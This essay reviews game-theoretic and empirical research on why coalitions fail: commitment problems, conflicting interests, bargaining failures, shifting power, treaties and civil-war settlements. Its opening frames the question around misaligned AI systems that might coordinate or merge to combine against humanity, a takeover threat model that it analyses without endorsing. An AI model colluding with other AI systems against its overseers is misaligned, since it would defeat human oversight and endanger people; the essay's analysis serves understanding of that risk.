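# Why coalitions fail: commitment problems versus conflicting interests, and what this implies for coalitions of AI systems

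## What separates a commitment problem from a conflict of interest?

A coalition is two or more parties who agree to act together while keeping their own goals. States form coalitions to fight wars, firms form them to hold up prices, and political parties form them to govern. A coalition fails if it breaks up or its members break its terms before it achieves its purpose. This definition excludes coalitions that never form. Any count of failures has to leave them out, because historians can list alliances that collapsed far more easily than alliances nobody signed.

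People often explain a coalition's failure by saying either that the partners could not trust each other's promises or that they wanted different things. Some way of making promises binding would have saved a coalition that failed from distrust, but partners who wanted different things may have had no agreement worth enforcing.

The distinction also matters for advanced AI, because misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, might combine against humanity, and software may be able to make promises that people cannot. In a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) listed the problems two corporations face when they trade: bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing opportunities because one side knows things the other does not. Dai suggested that two AI systems might prefer to merge to avoid some of these problems. A later post, *Strategic implications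 of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicts that AI systems will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans do. But a tool for making binding promises solves only the enforcement problem on Dai's list. How much it would help a coalition of AI systems depends on how often coalitions fail for lack of enforcement, and most of the evidence on that comes from human coalitions.

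### Promises and preferences

An actor makes a commitment, in the definition that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses, when it binds itself so that going back would be impossible or costly. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Enforcement is whatever makes the breach costly or impossible, whether a court, a hostage or a piece of software. (The same ability makes threats credible, so it serves extortion as well as cooperation.)

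A commitment problem exists when all parties prefer the same deal to no deal, but the deal fails because someone cannot credibly promise to keep it. A conflict of interest exists when the parties rank outcomes differently. Mild conflicts are common, even in coalitions that last, but in the extreme case no deal makes everyone better off. A third problem, bargaining failure, occurs when some deals would benefit everyone but the parties cannot agree on which to adopt.

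In the prisoner's dilemma, two partners must each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns 1. A partner earns more by cheating whether the other keeps the agreement (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0), so both cheat and end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. If a court fines each cheater more than 2, cheating earns less than 3 against a partner who keeps the agreement and less than 0 against one who cheats, so both keep it. Making the agreement enforceable raises each partner's earnings from 1 to 3 without changing what either of them wants.

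Distrust can make cooperation fail even when nobody would gain by cheating. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes the stag hunt, in which hunters who stay together catch a stag and all eat well. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit eats lightly and leaves the others with nothing. No hunter gains by leaving if the others stay, but one who doubts that they will stay may take the rabbit to be safe. A binding promise would solve this problem too, so fear of cheating counts as a commitment problem, just as cheating does.

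Suppose instead that each party gets 1 from cooperating and 2 from standing apart. Game theorists call this Deadlock. A contract would not help, because neither party would sign it. Oye gives the example of arms control. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to limits, they had nothing to coordinate. Oye also cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to check a conflict for Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a shared interest. This is sound advice for coalitions, because Deadlock and mutual cheating look alike from outside.

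Cases where only one party gains from cooperating are harder to classify. Suppose cooperation gives the first party 5 and the second 1, while each gets 2 by staying apart. The second party will refuse, but because the total is 6 together and only 4 apart, the first could transfer 2 and leave both with 3. If it can transfer the 2 in advance, or bind itself to do so later, a deal resolves the conflict of interest. If the second party has to rely on an unenforceable promise, they may not reach a deal. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, put language-model agents in situations of this kind, on game boards where one player could reach its goal alone and the other needed its partner's chips. One type of contract let players pledge part of their final score to each other. Across the whole study, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts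 the agents negotiated themselves could improve on ordinary trading.

Dividing a surplus raises a different difficulty. Suppose two parties can gain 100 by working together and nothing apart. Both prefer a 50–50 or a 70–30 split to no deal, and a contract could secure either split, but the parties must still agree on which one. If one party holds out for 70 and the other for 50, their demands add up to 120 and they get nothing. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, defines a bargaining problem as one in which all the parties prefer any of several workable agreements to none, but rank those agreements differently. They make offers and counteroffers, or hold out, usually without knowing the least the other side would accept. Fearon argues that most international cooperation involves a bargaining problem first and an enforcement problem second, and that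 the two can interact. Once the parties have settled on a split, a contract becomes useful because it stops a member from reopening the terms when its bargaining position improves.

### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that war is much harder to explain as a conflict of interest than it seems. That explanation, in which two states each prefer fighting to any settlement, had long been common.

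Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they go to war, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the winner takes all of it. Each side also loses the equivalent of 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. On average, war is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means less than 70 for A. Both sides therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. These splits are the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and A and B lose *a* and *b* from fighting, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*.

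The result assumes, among other things, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the parties can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. A lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as a war would spare both the damage of fighting, but the loser could still go to war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) therefore treats disputes over indivisible prizes as commitment problems.

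Looking for Deadlock first still makes sense for coalitions, even though Fearon concludes that rational states do not normally face it over war, largely because the two cases differ in what happens without a deal. War destroys things, so avoiding it leaves more to share. Parties who decline to form a coalition usually carry on separately, often without losing anything, and sometimes they do better that way. A bargaining range between enemies therefore doesn't guarantee that would-be partners have anything to gain from each other. Some aims also rule out a settlement. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give the example of a leader set on eradicating another religion, whom no concession may satisfy even if every agreement were enforceable.

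Even between enemies, the range of splits that both sides prefer to war can disappear. In lecture notes on the causes of war in *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that the standard derivation treats peace as free, although states often have to keep paying for the armies that maintain it. In the example above, no split beats war once those armies cost the two sides more than 20 in total. However, part of that spending is due to distrust. If states could bind themselves never to attack, they would need smaller armies, and the range might open again.

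### Private information and outside shocks

Parties can also fail to reach a deal when there is a range of deals that both would prefer to war. Suppose B overrates its own army and puts A's chance of winning at 30 percent instead of 60. B now thinks war is worth 60 to it, while A still thinks war is worth 50, so together they demand 110 out of 100. Talking may not help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. This problem, which Fearon calls private information with incentives to misrepresent it, is a separate cause of war from the inability to commit.

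Jackson and Morelli give an example that shows why. Country A is either strong, with a three-quarters chance of winning a war against B, or weak, with a one-quarter chance. B cannot tell which and thinks the two equally likely. If A is strong, it will not accept less than three quarters of the prize minus its cost of war. If A is weak, it can pretend to be strong and demand the same. To be sure of peace, B has to offer that much in both cases, which leaves B with a quarter of the prize plus A's cost of war. If B fights instead, it wins half the time on average but bears its own cost of war. So when war costs each side less than an eighth of the prize, B does better on average by fighting than by making an offer that guarantees peace. In that case, B would prefer to fight even if the settlement were sure to be enforced.

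Jackson and Morelli add two causes of bargaining failure to Fearon's list. Leaders may gain from a fight that harms their populations. And with three or more parties, every possible agreement may be one that some subgroup can block. For example, if any two of three partners can take 100 without the third, two of them can abandon an equal three-way split and take 50 each. The one left out can then win one of them back by offering 60. A binding contract would end this cycle for those who signed it, but it would not determine who signs with whom.

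Coalitions can also fail because of outside shocks, such as when an enemy defeats an alliance, a new competitor undercuts a cartel, or a prosecutor breaks one up. This can happen even when the members have kept every promise and want to continue, because a contract among them does not bind outsiders.

### The binding-contract test

We can sort most of these cases by asking whether the coalition would have held if its members could have bound themselves at the start without spending money or effort.

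| What ended the coalition, or kept it from forming | Would a free, binding contract have held it? |
|---|---|
| Members cheated, or feared cheating, on terms that all still preferred to no deal | Yes |
| Circumstances changed after signing, and a member came to prefer leaving | Yes, if the members would have bound themselves beforehand |
| The parties never agreed on a split | No |
| Private information kept the parties from a deal | No |
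| No deal made every party better off | No |
| An enemy, competitor or prosecutor destroyed it | No |

The narrow count of commitment failures includes only the first row. For example, two producers agree to restrict output and earn 3 each. One secretly sells extra to earn 5, the other finds out and does the same, and both drop to 1. Both producers preferred restricting output to this outcome the whole time.

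The broad count adds the second row. Suppose the same two producers keep their agreement until a new market opens in which the first can earn 6 alone. It leaves, and its partner falls back to 1. The narrow count excludes this case because the first producer no longer prefers the deal to no deal. No side payment would have kept it in the deal, since the partnership earns only 6 in total and the partner would have had to hand over its entire share. But a contract signed at the start would have kept it in. The first producer would have been willing to sign if it put the chance of such a market below two in five, because the certain 3 from a deal would then exceed its average earnings without one, which would be 1 if no market opened and 6 if one did. An ally that outgrows its need for an alliance is in much the same position.

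Whether to blame missing enforcement for a break-up of this second kind is partly a matter of judgement. The two producers' interests did conflict when the first producer left, and both wanted to be bound only at the start, before either knew what would happen. Powell warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if the cases it covers share nothing except that the parties could not bind themselves, and the broad count is more open to that criticism. Keeping the two counts separate shows how much an estimate depends on this judgement.

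The test also assumes that the contract captures what the parties meant. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a system for holding AI agents to formal agreements and notes that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

The payoffs in real coalitions are seldom known. Jackson and Morelli discuss the crusades, in which many national and smaller armies marched under a common religious flag. They quote a study by Fischer, which describes crusaders who carved their conquests into petty principalities, went on fighting each other in Europe, and lost the East because they could not reconcile their particular interests with the common cause. Jackson and Morelli partly blame the lack of credible commitments, along with the number of factions and poor information. If the missing commitments mattered more than the conflicting interests, an enforceable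 division of the conquests, agreed before the armies set out, might have kept more of them together, but if Fischer is right, few might have been willing to sign such a contract.

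## Can the two causes be told apart in practice?

Better records of what each party wanted would help with cases like the crusades, but would not settle every case. Two careful observers who know every payoff can still disagree about which cause explains a failure, because either party may later want to escape a deal that both want today.

### When power shifts

Suppose two allies, A and B, have conquered a province that yields 100 in each of two rounds, and they must decide how to share it. A is stronger for now. If A attacks B in the first round, the fighting destroys 10 in each round, and A can expect 70 percent of what is left. A therefore expects 126 of the remaining 180, and B expects 54.

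If A waits, B grows strong. A fight in the second round would again destroy 10, and A could then expect only 20 percent of the remaining 90, which is 18. B makes the last offer, so it offers A 18 and keeps 82. The most A can get by waiting is therefore 118, with all 100 in the first round and 18 in the second, which is less than A expects from fighting at once.

Yet both would gain from a binding contract that split the yield 65 to 35 in each round. A would get 130 instead of 126, and B would get 70 instead of 54. But B would have to hand over 65 in the second round, when A could win only 18 by fighting, and without a binding contract nothing would make B do it.

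Two observers can both have their facts right and still disagree about why the alliance failed. One applies the binding-contract test, finds that a contract would have saved the alliance, and records a commitment problem. The other notes that A attacked even though B had offered it the whole first-round yield. No concession seems able to satisfy A, so this observer records diverging interests.

The same shift in power can also put the example in the narrow count or only in the broad one, depending on whether A foresees it. In the original version, A foresees the shift and attacks because it fears that B will cheat on a split that both currently prefer to fighting, so the failure belongs in the narrow count. If A instead fails to foresee the shift and signs an unenforceable 65–35 agreement, it loses its share in the second round. By then B prefers a fight, which is worth 72 to it, to the agreed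 35, so the failure belongs only in the broad count.

Powell derived a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let *V* be the value of everything the parties have to divide, now and later. Let *D* be what the declining side can secure by fighting now, *R* what the rising side can secure now, and *R*′ what the rising side will be able to secure in the next round. The discount factor *δ* is a number below 1 that comes closer to 1 the more the parties care about the future. The rising side will insist on *R*′ later, whatever it promises today, so it can credibly leave the declining side no more than *V* − *δR*′. If *D* is larger than that, the declining side fights. Rearranging the terms gives

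*δR*′ − *R* > *V* − (*R* + *D*).

The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the surplus, which is what the parties save by not fighting. If power shifts from one round to the next by more than the surplus, every peaceful deal breaks down.

With no discounting, the surplus in the example is 200 − 126 − 54 = 20. What B could win in a fight rises from 54 to 72. This shift of 18 is smaller than the surplus, so Powell's condition does not hold. The alliance still fails, which is possible because the condition is sufficient for failure but not necessary. B makes the last offer and so gets 82 instead of 72, and its gain of 28 over the original 54 exceeds the surplus. If A made the last offer instead, it would keep 28 in the second round and could get as much as 128 by waiting, so it would have no need to fight. Whether the alliance survives therefore depends on who makes the last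 offer as well as on military strength.

Outside money could also save it. Powell points out in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that capital markets or foreign aid can help a party that has too little to offer now. If B borrowed 10 against its second-round income, it could pay A 110 at the start. With the later 18, A would have 128, which is more than it would get by fighting. The lender, rather than A, would then have to trust B to repay.

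The same condition covers two other causes of war. The first is an advantage to striking first. A state that negotiates instead gives its rival the chance to strike, which shifts power towards the rival. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and both states are patient, no split prevents an attack once a state's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is attacked first. The second is a concession that is itself a source of strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. States can sometimes avoid war by handing over territory in pieces that each change the balance of power slightly, but territory that changes it all at once, such as a mountain pass, is more dangerous.

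It is uncertain how often power shifts that fast. Powell concedes in the later chapter that the required shift may look implausibly large, partly because a side that sees itself weakening can spend more on arms.

### Does the label fit every failure?

Powell widens the category of commitment problems further by including disputes over indivisible prizes. Powell compares drawing lots for such a prize, instead of fighting over it, to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute would rather go to an arbitrator than to court if their chances are about the same, because arbitration is cheaper, but it achieves little if the loser can sue anyway. The same reasoning applies to states that enjoy gambling, since they too could gamble without the destruction of war.

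Powell concludes that war has two rational explanations, private information and commitment problems, whereas Fearon had counted three. One objection is that if some agreement is always better than fighting, then every war between well-informed enemies counts as a commitment problem, and the label cannot explain why some such enemies fight and others do not.

Powell largely accepts this. In the later chapter, a commitment problem exists whenever every equilibrium of a game is wasteful. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. The prisoner's dilemma and countless other games have commitment problems in this sense, so finding one is not an achievement in itself. Powell replies that the concept is useful only if a few mechanisms explain many cases. He finds one such mechanism, shifting power, in models of coups, long civil wars, and political parties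 that lock in rigid policies because they expect to lose office.

This reply makes the label "commitment problem" testable. If shifting power broke up an alliance, the member that left should have expected to become much weaker and should have left before that happened. If no one expected a shift, that explanation fails, even if a binding contract would still have held the alliance together. The label also doesn't automatically apply to partners who lose nothing by separating, because Powell's argument depends on the assumption that fighting causes losses.

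The outbreak of war in 1939 shows that telling the two causes apart still takes a lot of judgement. Powell uses the case to argue against explanations based on private information. Britain and France made growing concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted, yet Britain went to war after it had become more certain. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could not see how Britain could satisfy Hitler if Germany's real aim was territory in the east.

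One could classify the war between Britain and Germany as Deadlock, since Germany wanted land that Britain would not concede. Following Powell's reasoning, one could answer that both countries must have preferred some settlement to so destructive a war, but that nobody could have held Hitler to it. Germany had, after all, occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia within months of the Munich agreement. Powell himself describes the claim that the two countries would have fought even with full information as a judgement about a counterfactual.

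### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that a coalition faced only one problem. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states choose between two deals that are both better than no deal, but each state prefers a different one. Every attempt at cooperation has two stages. In the first, each state holds out for its preferred deal and goes without the benefits of a deal until one gives in. In the second, they live under the chosen deal, and each can profit by cheating until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

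A deal is easier to enforce if the states care about the future, can detect cheating quickly, would gain little by cheating, and would lose a lot if cooperation ended. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has less to lose.

But caring about the future also makes states bargain harder. The winner of the first stage will enjoy the better deal for years, and a patient state is more willing to wait for it. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the model's slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. If they discount the future by only 5 percent a year, the average wait is two years and the chance of agreement within a year falls to about 39 percent. As the discount rate approaches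 zero, the average wait grows without limit.

Stronger enforcement can therefore make bargaining worse, because the parties will hold out longer for good terms if they expect the deal to last. Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass as each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

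The result is less certain when the parties can propose compromises. If they can offer any split and know each other's payoffs, most bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they have private information, some models predict long delays and others predict none. In larger groups, the other members may go ahead without one that holds out. During talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany put pressure on Britain by threatening to form their own free trade area. A coalition with many members may therefore agree on terms faster than a pair would, provided that no member is indispensable.

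In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that conflict over distribution was the main obstacle to cooperation in the areas he studied, which were broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing by satellite. He found that states disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that no one can improve for one party without hurting another. For example, all states want to avoid radio interference, but each also wants the best frequencies. Fearon reads Krasner as claiming that, in general, such problems are more common than problems of cheating.

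In much research on negotiations, too, conflicting interests appear to hinder agreement more than fear of cheating does. Fearon cites Putnam and Bayne, who found little evidence that fear of cheating hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Some cartels have also broken down over how to share the market rather than over secret sales.

However, the evidence from negotiations suffers from a selection effect. States that expect each other to cheat have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the serious negotiations available to study are mainly those in which enforcement looked manageable. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that signed agreements have the same problem, because states promise only as much as they expect to be able to enforce. Fearon suggests looking at a whole policy area over time and asking whether leaders thought they were giving up large gains because agreements couldn't be enforced.

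He tries this on American–Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s, and the case turns out to support three readings:

- American governments argued that they could not enforce arms limits without inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union refused to admit any because it did not trust American promises not to use them for spying. On this reading, commitment problems on both sides blocked a deal.
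- The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could expect to reach, which is Deadlock.
- Fearon sees a bargaining contest. In a 1955 memo, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power cheaply. Dulles expected better terms later.

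The later history of US-Soviet arms control helps to separate the two causes. In the early 1960s, reconnaissance satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other without inspectors, which made the first strategic arms limitation talks feasible. The hardest questions in those talks were which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Poor monitoring had apparently ruled out some agreements, but the two sides still had to settle the terms after it improved.

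Disputes over "relative gains" cause similar confusion. A state may reject a profitable trade deal because its partner would profit more. If it fears that the partner will later use the extra wealth to coerce it, Fearon classes this as a commitment problem, since a credible promise never to coerce it would remove the fear. If it just wants a bigger share, the problem is bargaining. The two refusals look the same from outside, so a researcher needs evidence of what leaders feared. Fearon found little evidence of such fears in two well-known studies of trade disputes among the United States, Europe and Japan.

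### What treaties have to solve

Most of this evidence comes from cases that scholars picked because they were interesting. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, instead drew a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations in economics, the environment, human rights and security. For each one, researchers used the treaty's aims and historical background to infer which problems the parties had needed to solve. They could record several for the same treaty. An early sample of 145 treaties produced these figures, among others:

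| Koremenos's category | Meaning | Closest term in the binding-contract test | Share of treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement problem | Each party would gain by cheating while the others comply | Commitment problem | 27% |
| Commitment problem | A government wants to tie the hands of its successors | Commitment problem | 18% |
| Distribution problem | The parties prefer different versions of the deal | Bargaining problem | 28% |
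| Deadlock | The parties have no shared interest in a deal | Conflict of interest | 1% |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | The parties do not know what the deal will turn out to be worth | Possible change of circumstances | 66% |

In the article "The Continent of International Law," Koremenos (2013) put the share of international agreements with an enforcement problem at 30 percent and called such problems important but far from universal.

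Koremenos uses "commitment problem" more narrowly than the binding-contract test does. In a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius, for example, each state could gain by seizing the other's investments, which the researchers recorded as an enforcement problem. Mauritius also had a turbulent history and wanted to reassure investors that a future regime would keep its word, which the researchers recorded as a commitment problem. A binding contract would address both. Because one treaty can be counted under both problems, their shares can't simply be added. Between 27 and 45 percent of the early sample had at least one of the two.

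Contrary to what Krasner's view would suggest, distribution problems are not clearly more common than enforcement problems in these figures, but the totals depend on the mix of subjects. Almost half the treaties concerned economics, and 14 percent of those had a distribution problem, compared with 67 percent of the human rights treaties. If all four subjects had equal weight, the share with distribution problems would rise to about 34 percent, and the share with commitment problems in Koremenos's sense would fall to about 12 percent.

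The figures also don't show why treaties fail, because they describe only problems that states had to overcome in agreements they concluded. Deadlock is rare in the sample partly because states with no shared interest seldom sign anything. Enforcement problems may be underrepresented too, since the sample probably leaves out cases in which states could not devise adequate enforcement. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on the project, argues that states often will not even ratify a treaty that lacks the right provisions, and reports that most treaties that need a formal punishment clause have one.

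### What contracts leave out

Even a contract that says exactly what its parties meant cannot specify what each must do in every possible situation. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. According to Koremenos, parties leave gaps because they cannot think of every situation, because working out what to do in each would cost too much, and because some situations are too expensive to describe in terms that a court could verify.

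Suppose A and B sign the 65–35 contract for "the yield of the province", and B then discovers silver there. B keeps the silver because the contract does not mention it, and A accuses B of theft. As Fearon notes, unforeseen events make it unclear what counts as breaking an agreement. One observer would record this as cheating, while another would record it as a dispute over terms. Even a perfect enforcement mechanism would not help until someone decided what the contract meant.

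The parties to a treaty can let a court or an arbitrator fill its gaps. If that is why they use outsiders, less complete treaties should refer disputes to them more often. Koremenos tested this with two measures of completeness, built from features such as a treaty's length and precision and the complexity of the problem it addressed. A simple sum of the features had almost no correlation with referring disputes to outsiders (−0.03). A statistical index of what the features had in common had a strong correlation in the expected direction (−0.45). Support for the idea therefore depends on which measure is used.

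States also protect themselves by limiting how long or how firmly they are bound. *(Re)discovering the continent* describes a final sample of 234 agreements. The typical agreement has a fixed term, as do more than 80 percent of the economic ones. Some form of flexibility appears in 96 percent. These choices matter for the broad count, particularly because changed circumstances help predict which alliance treaties states violate. Governments that insist on an expiry date or an exit clause might well have refused to stay bound through such changes, and if so, the failure belongs in neither count.

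## How often does missing enforcement explain wars and failed peace settlements?

Studies of wars between states have to look for commitment problems indirectly, for instance in changes of relative power before the fighting, because nobody can observe what leaders would have signed if their promises had been binding. Civil wars offer a more direct test, because some peace settlements had an outside power ready to enforce them and others relied only on the parties' promises. A civil war settlement also resembles a coalition, since former enemies agree to run one state together while keeping their own goals.

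### Power shifts before wars between states

If shifting power is behind many wars, as Powell argues, the balance between the two sides should have moved unusually fast beforehand. Shirkey, in *Which Wars Spread*, measures this movement with a formula from Alex Weisiger's book *Logics of War* (2013). The formula compares the material capabilities of the two main opponents at the start and end of a five-year period that closes the year before the war. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the rising side's capabilities at those two dates, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the declining side's, the shift is

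1 − (*A*₁ × *B*₂) / (*A*₂ × *B*₁).

The shift is 0 if the balance stays the same and approaches 1 as the balance moves further. If the rising side grows by a quarter while its rival stays the same, the shift is 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2, which is about the average in Shirkey's data.

According to Shirkey, Weisiger expects wars that start from commitment problems to be unusually destructive. A declining state that cannot trust its rival's future promises gains little from slightly better terms, so it has to cripple the rival, perhaps by overthrowing its government or taking much of its territory. Such aims make the war longer and alarm neighbouring states, so Shirkey predicted that these wars would draw in more outside states.

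Shirkey studied 79 of the 94 wars between states from 1816 to 2008, leaving out those without the necessary data, and checked whether each state that was neutral at the outbreak joined later. Neutral states were more likely to join after larger shifts. Before 1945, a great power that bordered the war had a 33 percent chance of joining after an average shift and a 45 percent chance after a shift one standard deviation larger. Since 1945, those chances have been 7 and 11 percent. Larger shifts also more than doubled the risk that a belligerent would attack or occupy a neutral neighbour, which fits the idea that states fight these wars for more ambitious aims.

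These results do not show how many wars commitment problems caused, because the measure is continuous and Shirkey sets no threshold above which a war counts as a commitment-problem war. The measure is also a weak proxy because a declining state fights over the shift in power it expects, while the formula records only past shifts, as Shirkey acknowledges. Rapid shifts might also leave rivals disagreeing about who is now stronger, and a war that resulted would stem from private information. Most of the 15 missing wars involved newly independent states without five years of data, and power may well shift especially fast around such states.

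*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) combines experiments with a close study of decisions in three wars and a comparison of all the international wars in East Asia from 1900 to 2000. Quek concluded that the historical evidence, on balance, supports the commitment problem as a cause of war, and that enforcement reduces the danger. This conclusion concerns whether commitment problems cause wars, and cannot be used to estimate what share of wars they cause. Quek also left private information out of the historical tests, because every crisis involves some and historians cannot know everything each side hid. If commitment problems are easier to find in the archives than private information is, tallies of causes from case histories will probably overstate their role.

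### Why disarming exposes a rebel group

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, attributes the difference to disarmament. Two states that make peace keep their armies, so if one attacks again, the other can fight back about as well as before. The parties to a civil war who agree to share a state have to end up with a single army, so at some point the rebels must give up the force that made the government negotiate.

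Suppose a government and a rebel group are fighting over a state worth 100. Each expects to get 35 from fighting on and would get 50 from a settlement. If the rebels disarm and the government then attacks, the government gets 90 and the rebels get 5. The rebels will sign only if they think the chance that the government keeps its promise is at least two in three, because 50 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 35. Since the government would gain 40 by attacking, the rebels have little reason to be that confident. If they could keep their weapons, a broken promise would only return them to 35, so they would lose nothing by trying the settlement. An outside power could also make the settlement work by imposing a penalty of more than 40 on the government if it attacks.

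Walter concludes that the parties usually cannot design a safer transition themselves. Disarming in small steps postpones the danger, but one side eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. A plan that is 95 percent safe may not reassure a group that faces a 5 percent chance of annihilation. New courts and police forces help little because they have no track record and their staff come from the two warring sides.

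Robert Mugabe, a leader of the rebels in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), saw the problem in much the same way. In 1977 he said that he would rather have the rebels control the army and give the white prime minister, Ian Smith, every seat in parliament than win a majority of the seats and leave Smith the army. The rebels signed a settlement two years later, but only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them there until a new government took office.

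### Settlements with and without guarantors

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars from 1940 to 1990. The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 of them, and eight of those wars ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. In six of the 17, an outside power promised to protect the parties while they carried out the agreement, and all six settlements lasted. Only two of the other 11 wars ended in a lasting settlement. If guarantees had no effect and outside powers had picked six of the 17 at random, the chance that all six would have been wars with lasting settlements is about one in 440.

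The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantor, Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970, fit the theory because neither war left two organised armies that had to disarm in front of each other. Small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for men before each sizeable operation.

Across the six cases, Walter found that the weaker the outside guarantee, the more detailed the power-sharing. Sudan's rebels had little more than a promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, but their 1972 agreement gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement was backed by about 14,000 American troops and did little beyond setting up a coalition cabinet.

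The perfect record of guarantees depends partly on how Walter classified the cases. In August 1979 the parties in Chad signed an agreement that called for a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo. The force did not arrive on schedule, and the new joint government had broken down by March 1980. Walter appears to count Chad as a war without a guarantee. That makes sense as a test of actual enforcement, but the parties did not know when they signed that the force would not arrive on schedule. If the promise counts as a guarantee, guarantees worked in six cases out of seven. Lebanon is also a debatable success, because Walter treats the 1976 agreement as a lasting settlement, while most histories date the civil war from 1975 to 1990.

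Later the same year, *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (Walter 1997) used a stricter list of 29 larger civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1992, and this list leaves out both Lebanese cases. The paper separates talks that never produced a settlement from settlements that the parties signed and then abandoned.

| How far the parties got | Number of wars |
|---|---|
| No serious negotiations | 12 |
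| Negotiations, but no signed settlement | 4 |
| A signed settlement that broke down within five years | 5 |
| A signed settlement that lasted at least five years | 8 |

Five of the 13 signed settlements therefore failed. The paper also mentions treaties in Vietnam and Jordan that collapsed, although its table lists no signed settlement for either war. Counting those two, seven of 15 failed.

*Committing to Peace* (Walter 2002) reports that 62 percent of civil war negotiations from 1940 to 1992 led to a signed bargain, and that the parties never carried out almost half of these bargains. Of every 100 negotiations, then, 38 ended without a deal, about 29 ended in a deal that the parties did not carry out, and about 33 succeeded. These figures do not quite support Walter's conclusion that combatants find it harder to carry out a deal than to reach one. Fear of cheating may also explain some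 of the 38 failures to reach a deal. Nigeria's Ibo population, for instance, refused a ceasefire because they expected the government to massacre them. Other negotiations may have failed because the two sides wanted incompatible things.

The 2002 book suggests that different obstacles matter at different stages. The cost of the war and the rebels' goals influenced whether talks began. Territorial goals, a military stalemate and mediation made a bargain more likely, while outside guarantees and power-sharing had the most influence on whether the parties signed a settlement and carried it out. But enforcement may also matter earlier. *Committing to Bargain*, a dissertation on civil wars from 1945 to 1999, found that warring parties were more likely to start talks and strike bargains when the mediator was able and willing to punish bad faith. If so, counting broken settlements misses commitment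 problems that prevented talks or a bargain.

Power-sharing can partly substitute for a guarantor by giving each side leverage over the other. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the settlement divided more kinds of power (political, military, territorial or economic). Mattes and Savun (2009), in *Fostering Peace After Civil War*, distinguished terms that reduce each side's fear, such as power-sharing, from terms that make a return to war more costly, such as separating the troops. They concluded that the design of a settlement affects how long it lasts. In a 2010 study, they found that terms that reduce uncertainty also help peace last, which suggests that private information is another cause of failure. But the parties choose the terms themselves, so detailed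 settlements may last longer partly because parties that can agree on them already trust each other more.

### Do guarantors choose easy cases?

Walter gives two reasons to doubt that outside powers guaranteed only the settlements that would have held anyway, which would make the comparison misleading. First, the correlation between guarantees and success fell only from 0.84 to 0.78 when Walter excluded wars without negotiations, which had the least hope of a settlement. Second, Walter reasoned that parties who did not need a guarantor would have carried out their agreement as soon as they had settled their grievances. In practice, negotiating parties usually settled political and economic questions first and then struggled over security.

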